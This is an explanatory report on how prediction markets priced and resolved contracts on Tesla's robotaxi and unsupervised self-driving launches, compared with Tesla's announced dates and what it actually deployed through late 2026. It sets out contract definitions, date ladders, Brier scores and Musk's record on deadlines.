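# Prediction market forecasts of robotaxi launches compared with actual deployment

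## How a prediction market prices and settles a robotaxi launch

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell claims about future events, and the price of a claim serves as a forecast. Since 2025, traders have used these markets to bet on robotaxis, which are cars that carry paying passengers while software drives. The bets mostly concern two American companies. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Tesla, the electric-car maker that Elon Musk leads, has repeatedly announced dates by which its cars would do the same. Because the promises and bets are dated, anyone can compare them with what was on the road on those dates, so robotaxis offer a rare chance to check forecasts of AI in the physical world.

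It can be hard to tell whether a robotaxi launch meets a contract's terms. Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, but Tesla employees rode along to keep it safe, according to Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars quoted in DSHR's Blog (2025). Days later, a Tesla drove itself from the factory to its buyer, roughly half an hour away. Fortune (2025) reported that neither event satisfied Polymarket's contract on unsupervised driving.

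### From a question to a contract

A contract is a tradable claim that pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens by a stated date, and nothing otherwise. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest platforms, sell contracts for real money. Burch (2026), in *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail?*, puts their combined trading at $24 billion in April 2026. Polymarket settles trades in a digital dollar on a blockchain. Kalshi is an exchange regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. To list a new contract, Kalshi sends the regulator the terms and self-certifies the contract, as it did for a question on student debt in its *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2022).

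On Manifold, people bet mana, a play currency they cannot turn into cash, and any user can write a question. Metaculus has no trading. Its users enter a probability and stake no money, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* says the site is not a prediction market. Users can propose questions there too, but moderators select and edit them first.

The hard part of a robotaxi question is defining "driverless". The car industry grades automation from 0 to 5, and the AGI Friday newsletter post *We Regret To Inform You There Will Be No Tesla Robotaxis* explains the levels in plain words. Levels 0 and 1 cover ordinary cars and aids such as cruise control. At Level 2, the software drives, but a human must watch and be ready to grab the wheel at any moment. At Level 3, the human can read a book but must take over quickly when the car beeps. A Level 4 car drives itself within set limits, such as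 one city, and if it can't handle a situation, it stops safely without needing a human ready to take over. A Level 5 car can handle anything a human driver can.

Tesla calls its driving software Full Self-Driving (FSD), whatever the level. The supervised version requires an attentive human, which makes it Level 2. The Dutch vehicle authority approved this version in 2026 and stated in its official notice that "A vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving", according to a translation a user posted under Manifold's *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025). Unsupervised FSD would carry people without requiring anyone to pay attention.

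Some robotaxis carry a safety monitor, a company employee who watches the drive, often from the passenger seat, and may be able to stop the car. Templeton notes that every robotaxi company has tested with employees who could intervene, and that Waymo did so for a decade. The creator of the Manifold market tentatively decided that whether a car with a monitor and an empty driver's seat counts as supervised depends on the monitor's job. Under that ruling, the car is supervised if the monitor must watch the road with a finger on an emergency brake, but not if the monitor's button only makes the car pull over when it safely can.

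Remote staff also complicate the question of what counts as driverless. Under Level 4, a Waymo car that meets a blocked road can get guidance from a remote worker as long as the car keeps driving itself, but the worker can't steer it. Whoever writes the contract therefore has to choose whether to require an empty driver's seat, an empty car, no live remote supervision, or Level 4 automation. The same taxi ride can count as Yes under the first test and No under the others.

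### How trading sets the price

A new contract has no price until two traders take opposite sides of it. Suppose one offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No. Because the offers add up to $1, Polymarket matches them and uses the dollar to create one Yes share and one No share. Either trader can sell later. When the question is resolved, the winning share is worth $1 and the other is worth nothing.

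The probability Polymarket displays is normally the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. If buyers offer 34 cents and sellers want 40, the site displays 37%, though traders may not be able to buy or sell at 37 cents. When the gap exceeds 10 cents, the site instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be old.

A share's price gives the implied probability of the event, so 29 cents means about 29%. A trader who believes the true chance is 40% expects to gain 11 cents on every 29-cent share, and buying those shares pushes the price up. News moves prices in the same way. For example, Sherwood News reported that a Polymarket price on unsupervised FSD fell to a new low after Musk spoke on a Tesla earnings call.

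Kalshi also matches buyers with sellers. Manifold fills a bet first from other users' standing offers, then from an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. Metaculus's main forecast is a median of all users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones.

### Reading a timeline off a date ladder

Platforms often list the same event with several deadlines. Subtracting one deadline's probability from the next one's gives a rough chance that the event happens between them. A copy of Polymarket's *Tesla launches unsupervised full self driving (FSD) by...?*, captured on 12 January 2026, shows 29% for 31 March and 44% for 30 June, which implies about a 15% chance of a launch between those dates.

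| When unsupervised FSD launches | Arithmetic | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| By 31 March 2026 | first price | 29% |
| 1 April to 30 June 2026 | 44 − 29 | 15% |
| After 30 June 2026, or never | 100 − 44 | 56% |

A launch by March is also a launch by June, so subtracting the price of the March contract from the price of the June contract gives the implied chance of a launch between the two dates. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, uses the same method for interest rates. A contract on a rate above 4.0% last traded at 40 cents and one on a rate above 4.25% at 22 cents, so the implied chance of a rate between the two was 18%.

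The 15% is the chance as seen from January. If March passed without a launch, the chance of a second-quarter launch would be 15 out of the remaining 71, or about 21%. That is lower than the 29% for the period up to the end of March, even though the second quarter is longer (91 days against 78), which is odd for a technology that should get closer to launch with time. Perhaps traders gave some credit to a near-term company target, or one of the prices was a few cents off. If each price could be wrong by 3 cents, the 15% could be anywhere from 9% to 21%. The ladder also has no rung beyond June, so its prices do not show how likely a later launch is compared with no launch at all.

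Metaculus can ask forecasters for a probability distribution over possible dates, which avoids subtracting the probability for one deadline from that for another. In January 2025, the median forecast for when a driverless taxi service would be available to Metaculus users was 23 December 2026. Forecasters put a 25% probability on a date before 20 July 2025 and 25% on a date after the end of 2028, including 6.6% on dates beyond the end of the question's scale.

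### Who decides the result

Resolution is the decision that a question has ended Yes, No or N/A under its written rules. On Polymarket, anyone can propose the answer by posting a bond, typically $750. Others then have two hours to object by posting their own bond. The first objection leads to a new proposal, and a second leads to a vote among holders of UMA, a crypto token. A disputed case takes four to six days. Polymarket can also publish a clarification during trading, as long as it does not change the basic intent of the question.

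Kalshi decides outcomes itself. According to its *Market Outcomes*, the company applies each contract's terms to the source the contract names, and its *Market FAQs* says a common wait is about three hours. Kalshi's *Rulebook* (2024) provides for an Outcome Review Committee for disputes, which DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* describes as a board committee with binding powers. This process works well when a statistics office publishes a number, but no such office announces the day a taxi stopped needing supervision. The source for Polymarket's January 2026 ladder was "a consensus of credible reporting".

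On Manifold, the person who wrote the question also decides it, using their own judgment. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, moderators can overturn a result only in exceptional cases. The creator of the Level 4 market also writes AGI Friday, where in April 2025 they staked their credibility on the prediction that Tesla would not launch a Level 4 service in Austin that summer. They acknowledged that betting in the market might give them a conflict of interest, and responded with a 14-point list of rulings, which they kept adding to for months. The process was very open, but traders were still partly betting on how one person would read the evidence.

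Resolving a Manifold market as N/A cancels it and returns everyone's mana. *Will Tesla launch unsupervised full self driving as a paid service*, a Manifold market about a June 2025 launch in Austin, ended this way. If a market's creator stops responding after it closes, three moderators can settle it if they all agree; otherwise it resolves N/A. On Metaculus, only administrators resolve questions. They can declare a question Ambiguous when nobody can establish the facts, or Annulled when an assumption behind it has failed. Metaculus scores neither kind, so the worst-worded questions tend to be left out of its track record.

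### Why a price can differ from a considered probability

Some contracts have so few traders that one determined buyer can move the price. Struct, a site that copies Polymarket data, lists 408 traders for the contract on unsupervised FSD by June 2025. Prices are especially noisy for contracts on unlikely outcomes. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* finds a gap of 13% to 18% between buying and selling quotes for the least likely tenth of Polymarket contracts. High volume is only partly reassuring, because about a quarter of Polymarket's past volume was people trading with themselves, according to a Columbia University estimate cited by Burch.

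Traders' money is also tied up until the deadline. Katten's *Trading on Tomorrow* (2026) explains that traders have so far had to put up their maximum possible loss at the time of the trade. Someone who is certain that no launch will happen within a year could pay 97 cents for a No share that returns $1, but that is a gain of about 3%, and they could earn 4% elsewhere. They therefore leave the Yes price at 3 cents even though they believe it should be zero. Polymarket reduces this distortion by paying users about 4% on their collateral, according to Burch, and Manifold does so by lending mana against open positions. The distortion should matter most for cheap contracts with distant deadlines.

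For robotaxis I'd expect the rules to matter more than either, if the case of the safety monitor is any guide.

Suppose traders see a 50% chance that Tesla launches with monitors on board, and a 20% chance that such a launch would count. They also see a 15% chance of a launch with empty cars, which would certainly count. The fair price is 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.15, or 25 cents. A reader who takes that price as the chance of a launch with empty cars overestimates the chance by 10 percentage points, even though the traders priced the contract correctly.

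Katten notes that prices reflect traders' preferences as well as their beliefs. A Tesla shareholder might buy No to insure against a disappointing year, and an admirer of Musk might buy Yes for fun.

### Scoring forecasts, and how accurate markets have been

The usual yardstick is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

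Brier score = (p − o)²

A lower score is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if the event doesn't happen and 0.09 if it does. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have done better by always answering 50%.

The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, which gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a simpler rule that awards the probability given to the correct answer. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects 0.58 points for reporting 70% and 0.70 for reporting 100%, so exaggerating raises the expected score. Under the Brier score, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. The forecasts in a date ladder are not independent. One long delay can make several of them wrong at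 once, so averaging their scores counts much the same error several times.

The best recent evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from economics. Diercks and colleagues found that since 2022, the most likely outcome on Kalshi the day before each Federal Reserve meeting matched the interest-rate decision every time. About 150 days ahead, Kalshi's errors were close to those of professional forecasters. Its median forecast of headline inflation was off by an average of 0.063 percentage points, compared with 0.081 for the Bloomberg consensus of economists. For core inflation and unemployment, the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Unlike robotaxi launches, these events recur on a schedule and end in an official number.

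Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used a broader dataset of 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to test calibration, meaning whether events priced at 70 cents happen about 70% of the time. Calibration varied by subject. Political prices were too close to 50%, so a 70-cent contract a week before the result corresponded to roughly an 83% chance. Weather prices in the last two days before the result were too extreme. Prices more than a month from the result also tended to be too close to 50%.

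Forecasts may not require real money to be accurate. Burch recounts that play-money forecasts on the site NewsFutures were as accurate as those on a real-money exchange over the 2003–2004 American football season. Metaculus reports that its pooled forecast beat 99.5% of entrants in one large 2023 tournament and 97.7% in the following year's.

None of this evidence measures technology launches directly. Sports, politics and crypto make up over 90% of volume on both big platforms, and Le groups launches under "Other" with celebrity events and meme markets. Still, Le's average correction for prices more than a month out gives a rough idea of how far launch prices might be off. Applying that correction to the January 2026 ladder, and ignoring any general lean towards Yes or No, would lower the March figure from 29% to about 23% and the June figure from 44% to about 42%.

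## Tesla's announced self-driving dates and what was delivered

A trader pricing a Tesla launch in 2025 could start from the base rate, or how often similar promises had come true. In December 2015 Musk expected complete autonomy in about two years, and in June 2016 in less than two, according to quotations in DSHR's Blog. WTOP (2024) reprints a January 2016 post in which Musk said that in about two years an owner in Los Angeles could summon a car from New York. In March 2018 he expected self-driving to cover "essentially all modes of driving" by the end of 2019. For years, the predicted date stayed between one and two years away.

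The table lists twelve promises specific enough to check. It omits vaguer ones, such as Musk's remark in January 2022 that he would be shocked if FSD did not become safer than a human that year. People still disagree about how to compare FSD's safety with a human's.

| Made | Promise | Deadline | What existed at the deadline | Delay as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | No such drive | About 8 years, and then with a human supervising |
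| February 2019 | Cars drive door to door without an intervention | End of 2019 | No such feature | Up to 6 years, and then with a human supervising |
| April 2019 | Robotaxis in service, a million of them | End of 2020 | No robotaxis | 5 years to the first driverless rides; still far from a million |
| January 2025 | Paid rides in Austin with no one in the car | June 2025 | Paid rides with employees on board | 7 months |
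| January 2025 | Service in "several cities" | End of 2025 | Austin with monitors, San Francisco Bay Area with drivers | About 6 months or less |
| January 2025 | Owners' cars drive unsupervised in Texas | End of 2025 | Supervised FSD only | 11 months and counting |
| July 2025 | Autonomous rides for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Two metro areas, with employees on board | 11 months and counting |
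| October 2025 | No safety drivers in parts of Austin | End of 2025 | Monitors on board | Under a month |
| October 2025 | Service in eight to ten metro areas | End of 2025 | Two | 10 months |
| October 2025 | 500 cars in Austin and 1,000 in the Bay Area | End of 2025 | 44 in Austin, on a February 2026 count | 11 months and counting |
| October 2025 | Production of the Cybercab begins | April to June 2026 | Production under way | None |
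| October 2026 | Customers receive Cybercabs | End of 2026 | Not yet due | Open |

### The promises before 2025

On a press call in October 2016, Musk said a Tesla would drive from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square by the end of 2017 "without the need for a single touch, including the charging", as quoted by Inverse. Fehrenbacher (2016) reported the same deadline. Musk repeated the promise in a 2017 TED talk and narrowed the date to November or December, according to BGR's *Elon Musk Says A Model S Will Drive Itself From New York*. Business Insider (2019) reported that no Tesla had made the trip by March 2019 and that Musk now expected cars to need no driver intervention by 2020.

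Tesla owners eventually made the coast-to-coast drive themselves. CleanTechnica's *A Tesla Completes Coast-to-Coast Journey Driving Itself the Whole Way* (January 2026) reported that David Moss had ridden 2,732 miles from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, in two days and 20 hours without taking over. Tesla promoted the same trip in *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026). A few weeks later, according to The Drive, another team went hands-off from Los Angeles to New York, the route Musk had named. Both cars ran the supervised software, so a person was responsible for every mile. Tesla has still not given the demonstration of full autonomy that Musk promised.

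Tesla's robotaxi promise dates from an investor event in April 2019, where Musk said, "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robo-taxis for Tesla next year" (SouthGATV, *Elon Musk sets bold goals. But has he delivered?*). He predicted a million cars on the road by 2020, as Hetzner (2025) recalled in *Tesla bulls have been waiting years for this day*, shortly before the Austin launch. At the end of 2020, Tesla had no taxi service.

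### The promises of 2025

From January 2025, the promises had closer deadlines and named particular cities. On an earnings call that month, Musk said Tesla would launch a paid service in Austin in June, "unsupervised, no one in the car", and be in "several cities" by the end of the year. *Elon Musk says Tesla paid robotaxi service launching in Austin in June* (Mathews, 2025) described this as far ahead of what analysts and industry insiders thought realistic. Two weeks earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that unsupervised FSD for owners was due on Texas roads within 11 months. In July, Musk added that Tesla would "probably" have autonomous ride-hailing for about half the US population by year-end (quoted in *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service*, DSHR's Blog, 2026).

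In October 2025, ten weeks before the year-end deadline, Musk gave two versions of the same promise in one answer, according to AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). He first expected no safety drivers in "large parts of Austin" by the end of the year, then none "at least in parts of Austin" within a few months. Tesla missed the first target and roughly met the second. Musk also expected service in eight to ten metro areas by year-end, including some in Nevada, Florida and Arizona, subject to regulators' approval.

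Days later, on the All-In podcast, Musk forecast 500 cars in Austin and 1,000 in the Bay Area by the end of December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla to ramp to 500 Robotaxis in Austin, 1,000 in Bay Area*. In late February, the independent website Robotaxi Tracker listed 44 active cars in Austin, according to Levin (2026) in *Waymo's Expansion Is Leaving Tesla In The Dust*. That is 9% of Musk's forecast for the city.

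Tesla kept one promise from the October 2025 call. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reported that Musk said the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, would enter production in the second quarter of 2026. Production began in April 2026.

### From monitored rides to empty cars

*Elon Musk says Tesla robotaxi service is already on San Francisco roads* (Mathews, 2024) reported that Tesla had been testing ride-hailing with its own employees in the Bay Area since at least October 2024. The Austin service opened on 22 June 2025, the date Musk had "tentatively" given earlier that month. It had 10 to 12 cars, each with a Tesla employee on board, and served invited guests in a limited zone for $4.20 a ride. According to DSHR's Blog, on the first day a rider filmed his car crossing into a lane meant for oncoming traffic, and federal safety regulators began looking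 into it.

Tesla later opened the app to anyone, but people outside Austin and the Bay Area could only join a waitlist, according to the podcast Car Curious. Cars in Austin had no one in the driver's seat and a human monitor in the passenger seat, while cars in the Bay Area had a driver at the wheel. In a February 2026 filing with California's utilities regulator, Tesla described the Bay Area service as supervised FSD with a licensed driver, backed by remote staff. In the same filing, Tesla opposed a proposal to stop such services from calling themselves robotaxis, according to an Electrek report by Fred Lambert quoted on DSHR's Blog.

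In January 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin without a monitor in the car, though Levin found in late February that it was removing monitors slowly. DSHR's Blog wrote that same week that Tesla's human supervisor in Austin sat either in the passenger seat or in a chase car, so a ride with no monitor in the car could still be supervised.

Tesla expanded next to Dallas and Houston. Less than a year after Musk's remark about half the population, Kara Carlson reported 59 vehicles across three Texas cities, in a news report quoted in the same source. Tesla opened service in Miami by the end of July and in Orlando and Tampa late that month. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that by early September most cars outside the Bay Area ran without monitors, and the fleet's unsupervised miles had risen from 380,000 in late July to more than a million.

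The Cybercab started carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) reports that one rider's 10-minute trip took 70 minutes because the car could not use highways. In Houston, Tesla's rocket-shaped service map included downtown spots where the cars would not go, according to Robotaxi Tracker's creator, cited in *Tesla's rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly 'fake'* (Lambert, 2026). A city's presence on Tesla's list therefore does not necessarily mean that the cars serve the whole area Tesla maps there.

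Tesla opened its Fort Worth service without safety monitors on 2 November, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). San Antonio followed on 9 November, according to DoNews' *特斯拉Robotaxi服务落地圣安东尼奥* (2026). That made eight cities with driverless service. Ten days later the Cybercab reached Dallas, and Kothari confirmed in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that Bay Area cars still had drivers. In early December Tesla extended its Austin zone to the suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park and announced that the Cybercab would start in Miami on 10 December, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

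The San Antonio launch also brought Tesla to the eight metro areas it had promised, but only if the Bay Area counts, where its cars have drivers. Its eight driverless cities cover seven metro areas because Dallas and Fort Worth share one. Tesla has reached Florida but not Nevada or Arizona. In October 2026 it named Las Vegas and Phoenix among its next four markets, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla eyes San Antonio for Cybercab launch as robotaxi race heats up* (2026). Tesla is still far from serving half the US population. Texas and Florida together hold about a sixth of it, and Tesla serves only parts of some cities there.

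Some of Tesla's deadlines have not yet passed. Tesla said in October that Cybercabs might reach customers by the end of 2026 (Dow, 2026, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*). By mid-November it was inviting selected customers to buy one, but Kothari found it unclear how the car would meet federal safety standards. The federal car-safety regulator had sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified the Cybercab, with answers due on 30 October (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). Musk also said in January 2025 that owners could "probably" add their own cars to the taxi fleet in 2026, but in September owners still had only supervised software.

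### How often the dates held

Eight of the twelve promises had deadlines five to 20 months away, close enough to a year to group together. Tesla kept one of the eight (12.5%) in full and on time, a factory date for the Cybercab. It met two others on time in a weaker form, launching in Austin in June and adding a second market by December, but with employees in the cars. It missed the other five outright: the coast-to-coast drive, door-to-door driving, robotaxis in 2020, unsupervised software for owners, and service for half the population.

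The eight promises above are a tiny sample, and famous missed deadlines are easier to find than deadlines that were met. The New York Times reviewed more than 69,000 of Musk's posts and public comments and found 602 business goals with deadlines, according to NDTV. Musk met about 19% of them on time. Another 35% came late or never, 33% were too vague or lacked an update, and 13% were not yet due. Leaving out the goals not yet due raises the success rate to about 22%, and leaving out the unclear ones as well raises it to 35%. The 602 goals include rockets and brain implants, so they are less relevant to robotaxis than the eight promises, but in both counts Musk missed more deadlines than he met.

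Musk's record has also worsened. The Daily Beast, citing the same analysis, reported that he fulfilled nearly three-quarters of the goals he announced in 2015 and fewer than half of those from 2020. FlowingData (2026) notes that the number of goals he achieved per year had barely changed in five years while the number he missed kept rising. A forecaster in 2025 who relied on his early reputation would have overestimated his chances of meeting his goals.

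Musk often hedges, and a forecast made with "probably" can fail without being unreasonable. But if "probably" means 60% and the promises were independent, the chance of keeping at most one of eight would be under 1%. They aren't fully independent, so the true chance is higher, but keeping at most one would still be a poor result for someone who was right 60% of the time.

Tesla's delays on promises it made in 2025 have so far been shorter than its earlier ones. The robotaxis promised for 2020 arrived five years late, and the coast-to-coast drive happened eight years late. In 2025, Tesla made seven promises that it did not keep in full by their deadlines. By December 2026 it had fulfilled four of them, with delays ranging from under a month to ten months. The other three were still unfulfilled, and each was already 11 months late. The median delay for the seven is ten months, counting the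 three unfulfilled promises as the longest delays.

The best argument in Tesla's favour is that it delivers eventually, even if late. Musk said in 2019, "Sometimes I'm not on time," but added that he and Tesla get it done. Tesla had no driverless service in any city at the start of 2026 and operated in eight cities in November. Its fleet grew to more than 1,300 cars, including the supervised ones in California. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles. Tesla reported reaching 10 million about 17 months after its launch, though it did not say whether the total includes supervised driving.

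Always predicting that Tesla would not deliver would therefore have worked well for its announced deadlines but badly for later ones. On the eight promises with a horizon of about a year, a forecaster who always answered 0% would have a Brier score of 0.125 (lower is better), compared with 0.114 for always answering 19% and 0.875 for believing every date. If the question had instead been whether each of the seven late promises from 2025 would come true by early December 2026, always answering 0% would score 0.57, more than twice as bad as always answering 50%.

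## Markets on Tesla's driverless launch dates: prices, wording and outcomes

### The June 2025 contract

The largest of these contracts was on whether Tesla would launch a driverless taxi service before July 2025. Tesla opened its Austin service on 22 June, and the odds dropped. On 30 June, Hetzner (2025) reported a price of 2%, with $7.2 million bet, in *Tesla’s robotaxi service launched last week*.

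The market's rules, as copied in Accrue's *Will Tesla launch a driverless Robotaxi service before July?*, excluded services for "invite-only testers", and Tesla was choosing its riders, many of them fans with large online followings. The rules allowed Tesla's safety monitor in the passenger seat, since a person could ride along for emergencies as long as they did not sit where they could take control and did not drive the car in normal operation. If Tesla had opened the app to everyone in Austin that day, a Yes share priced at 2 cents could have paid $1. One account had bought 420,000 Yes shares at an average of 12 cents, about $50,000 in all, and would have lost 86% of that by selling.

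Trading in the June contract eventually reached $11.9 million. The available copies don't include an official record of its result, but Polymarket's July contract had the same wording, and Struct shows that contract's last trades at 99.9 cents for No. A June launch would also have met the July deadline, so the June contract must have resolved to No as well if Polymarket applied its rules consistently.

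Two Manifold markets resolved differently on the same launch. *Will Robotaxis roll out in Austin as planned?* required Level 4 automation with no safety driver, and it resolved No on 3 July. The creator of another market, on Musk's promises, resolved the June launch as 85% Yes, deducting 15 points for the safety monitor.

### Two definitions on one platform

Polymarket's contracts on unsupervised FSD, each with a different deadline, had stricter rules than the driverless-service contracts. A service did not qualify if any human, in the car or remote, had to supervise continuously or "remain ready to intervene at any moment". A service with an employee in the passenger seat holding a stop button could therefore satisfy the driverless-service contracts but not the ones on unsupervised FSD.

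| Polymarket contract | Deadline | Volume | Last recorded price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless service | 30 June 2025 | $11.9 million | Yes at 2%, on the last day |
| Driverless service | 31 July 2025 | $2 million | No at 99.9¢ |
| Driverless service | 31 December 2025 | $2 million | Yes at 99.9¢, about September 2025 |
| Driverless service | 30 June 2026 | $182,000 | Yes at 99.9¢, about September 2025 |
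| Unsupervised FSD | 30 June 2025 | $298,000 | No at 99.9¢ |
| Unsupervised FSD | 31 October 2025 | $185,000 | No at 99.9¢ |
| Unsupervised FSD | 31 December 2025 | $1 million | No at 99.9¢, about January 2026 |
| Unsupervised FSD | 31 March 2026 | $192,000 by 12 January | 53%, by late February |
| Unsupervised FSD | 30 June 2026 | $240,000 by 12 January | 71%, by late February |
| Driverless service in California | 30 June 2026 | $108,000 | Yes at 5–6¢, mid-June 2026 |

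Struct lists trades, not formal results, so a price of 99.9 cents is strong evidence of an outcome but doesn't confirm it. Trading in the December 2025 service contract stopped more than three months before the deadline, which makes sense only if traders considered the outcome settled. Trading in the June 2026 version stopped at about the same time and the same price. Tesla's decision to open its app to the public is a likely trigger, since it removed the invitation problem, although the monitors stayed.

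The unsupervised-FSD prices fell instead. Molla, in *After Tesla earnings, prediction markets think unsupervised FSD is less likely*, reported that the odds for 2025 had been "pretty high" until the June launch and were at their lowest since May by late October. The launch was bad news for Yes holders because it showed that Tesla still wanted a person in the car. By the time the December contract stopped trading, with No at 99.9 cents, Polymarket had apparently paid out Yes on a driverless taxi service in 2025 and No on unsupervised driving in the same year.

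Manifold's *Will Tesla have driverless ride-hailing in the US by end of year?* (2025) set an even stricter test, requiring 10,000 fully autonomous rides with no human available as a backup. It traded at 45% in early August and resolved No on 19 January 2026. Another Manifold market used Polymarket's ladder rules for 11 deadlines, but all 11 questions resolved N/A on 31 August 2025.

Tesla gave its first Austin rides without a monitor in the car on 22 January 2026, but they did not settle Polymarket's markets on its driverless launch date. A TechCrunch report quoted in *Tracking Tesla's Progress on Autonomy and Robotics* described a few such cars mixed in with the monitored fleet, apparently with a chase car following. Ten days before those rides, Polymarket prices implied a 29% chance of a launch by the March deadline and a 44% chance by the June deadline. By late February, the chances had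 risen to 53% and 71%, according to *Tesla's Unsupervised FSD*, an AI-written podcast whose own estimate for March was 34%.

Both prices would have been close to 100% if traders had been sure that the January rides counted. Someone watching from a chase car might count as continuous supervision, and a handful of cars might not be "broadly accessible", as the rules required. Much of the remaining doubt was probably about whether the existing service qualified. No available record shows how Polymarket settled the March and June 2026 markets.

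### Kalshi's one-line rule

Kalshi's contract predates the Austin plan. CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) lists the contract as certified on 11 April 2024. According to a summary on Barchart, the contract would resolve Yes if Tesla "released its robotaxi service to the public" before 2026. The summary does not mention safety monitors or an empty driver's seat.

BreakingAC's *Is the Tesla robotaxi public release coming soon?* (2025) reported odds above 70% for most of May 2025, with a peak of 81% on 17 May. The Barchart summary gave 68% around early August, and Quiver Quantitative gave 80% about a month later. So traders had regained confidence in a public release while the outlook for unsupervised driving was getting worse. No record is available of how Kalshi settled this contract either.

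Kalshi wrote much more detailed terms for a separate contract on unsupervised FSD, which it certified in February 2025. But *UFSD* still leaves room for dispute over the passenger-seat monitor. It gives a car with an empty driver's seat as an example of unsupervised driving, but also requires that no human driver be needed to supervise or intervene. The exclusions mention a "licensed driver", so traders could argue over whether an employee in the front passenger seat was acting as one. Tesla and Musk were among the 18 sources Kalshi named for deciding the outcome.

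### The Level 4 question on Manifold

Daniel Reeves, who writes AGI Friday, created the Manifold market on whether Tesla would launch Level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025. Unlike Polymarket, he did not resolve the market on the basis that the launch was invitation-only. He accepted a waitlist, gave Tesla until the end of August, and then ruled that the launch was public enough. The remaining question was whether the cars counted as Level 4 with a safety monitor on board.

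In July, Manifold's *Will Tesla launch level 4 robotaxis this summer?* (2025) stood at 50%. One trader used SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the levels, to argue for Yes. A Level 3 car may ask a human to take over, which a monitor in the passenger seat cannot do, and the standard doesn't allow fractional levels. The trader concluded that the cars must be at Level 4, with the monitor as an extra precaution. Reeves replied that the same all-or-nothing logic could put them at Level 2, because a Level 3 car lets the human stop watching the road.

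The monitor's actions were better evidence of supervision than where the monitor sat. Sherwood News described a video from the first days of service in which a delivery truck reversed towards the spot where a robotaxi was trying to pull in. The monitor pressed a button on the screen and the car stopped in its lane. This looks like real-time supervision, though a single intervention cannot prove that the car would otherwise have hit the truck.

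Supporters of Yes pointed to the car that drove itself from the factory to its buyer with nobody inside. Reeves suspected that a remote employee had been ready to stop it. Another trader thought this unlikely because Tesla would have had to put remote-driving software into its production cars. Reeves then suggested that a remote stop button would have been enough.

Over the following months he proposed several ways to settle the matter:

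- Remote supervision: Tesla had to show that its remote staff were not watching and controlling the cars in real time. If it had not opened up about this and about interventions by 22 June 2026, a year after the launch, he would presume No.
- Crash data: the cars had to be at least as safe as human drivers.
- Growth: miles with an empty driver's seat should rise roughly exponentially in the year after launch. Reeves offered this one tentatively.

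The result of the crash test depended heavily on what counted as a crash. DSHR's Blog quotes an estimate of 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles, with monitors on board. That was nearly four times the normal rate by Tesla's own figures for ordinary drivers, and nearly nine times the rate by Reeves's figure of one non-fatal human crash per 500,000 miles. A trader then posted an analysis that excluded parking-lot dents and crashes in which the robotaxi was stationary. It gave 417,000 miles per incident for February 2026, but Reeves questioned its mileage estimates.

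A crash-free record over a short distance would have been weak evidence of safety. A driver who averages one crash per 500,000 miles has an 82% chance of covering 100,000 miles without a crash, and one who crashes twice as often has a 67% chance. Reeves wrote in AGI Friday that his Tesla had driven him thousands of miles without a safety-critical intervention, but that even a lifetime of driving was too little data.

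Tesla seemed to be doing poorly on the growth test in early 2026. Reeves noted that the company had charted its cumulative miles, and suspected a monthly chart would have looked flat. A trader counted six unsupervised cars among the 51 active in Austin, and the tracking site later showed the fleet shrinking.

By then, Reeves had changed the title to ask whether "we" would conclude that Tesla had launched Level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025. The price was 4% on 13 October, 13% on 29 October and 11% in April 2026. In the comments, he said four conditions still had to hold for the market to resolve Yes: no hidden supervision, crash data no worse than for humans, exponential growth, and much the same hardware and software as in August 2025. If these were independent and each had a 55% chance, the probability of Yes would be about 9%, which was the price when he commented.

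The last condition meant that late success would hardly help Yes holders, because a breakthrough in 2026 would suggest that the 2025 cars had lacked something. BASENOR's *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year* (2026), a vendor's blog post that relies on a social media post, reported that Tesla had stopped using the monitors in Austin by the anniversary. That would have removed one of Reeves's grounds for No, but the demand for openness about remote staff would still have applied. The available copies of the market do not show a final resolution.

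### Did traders misjudge regulation?

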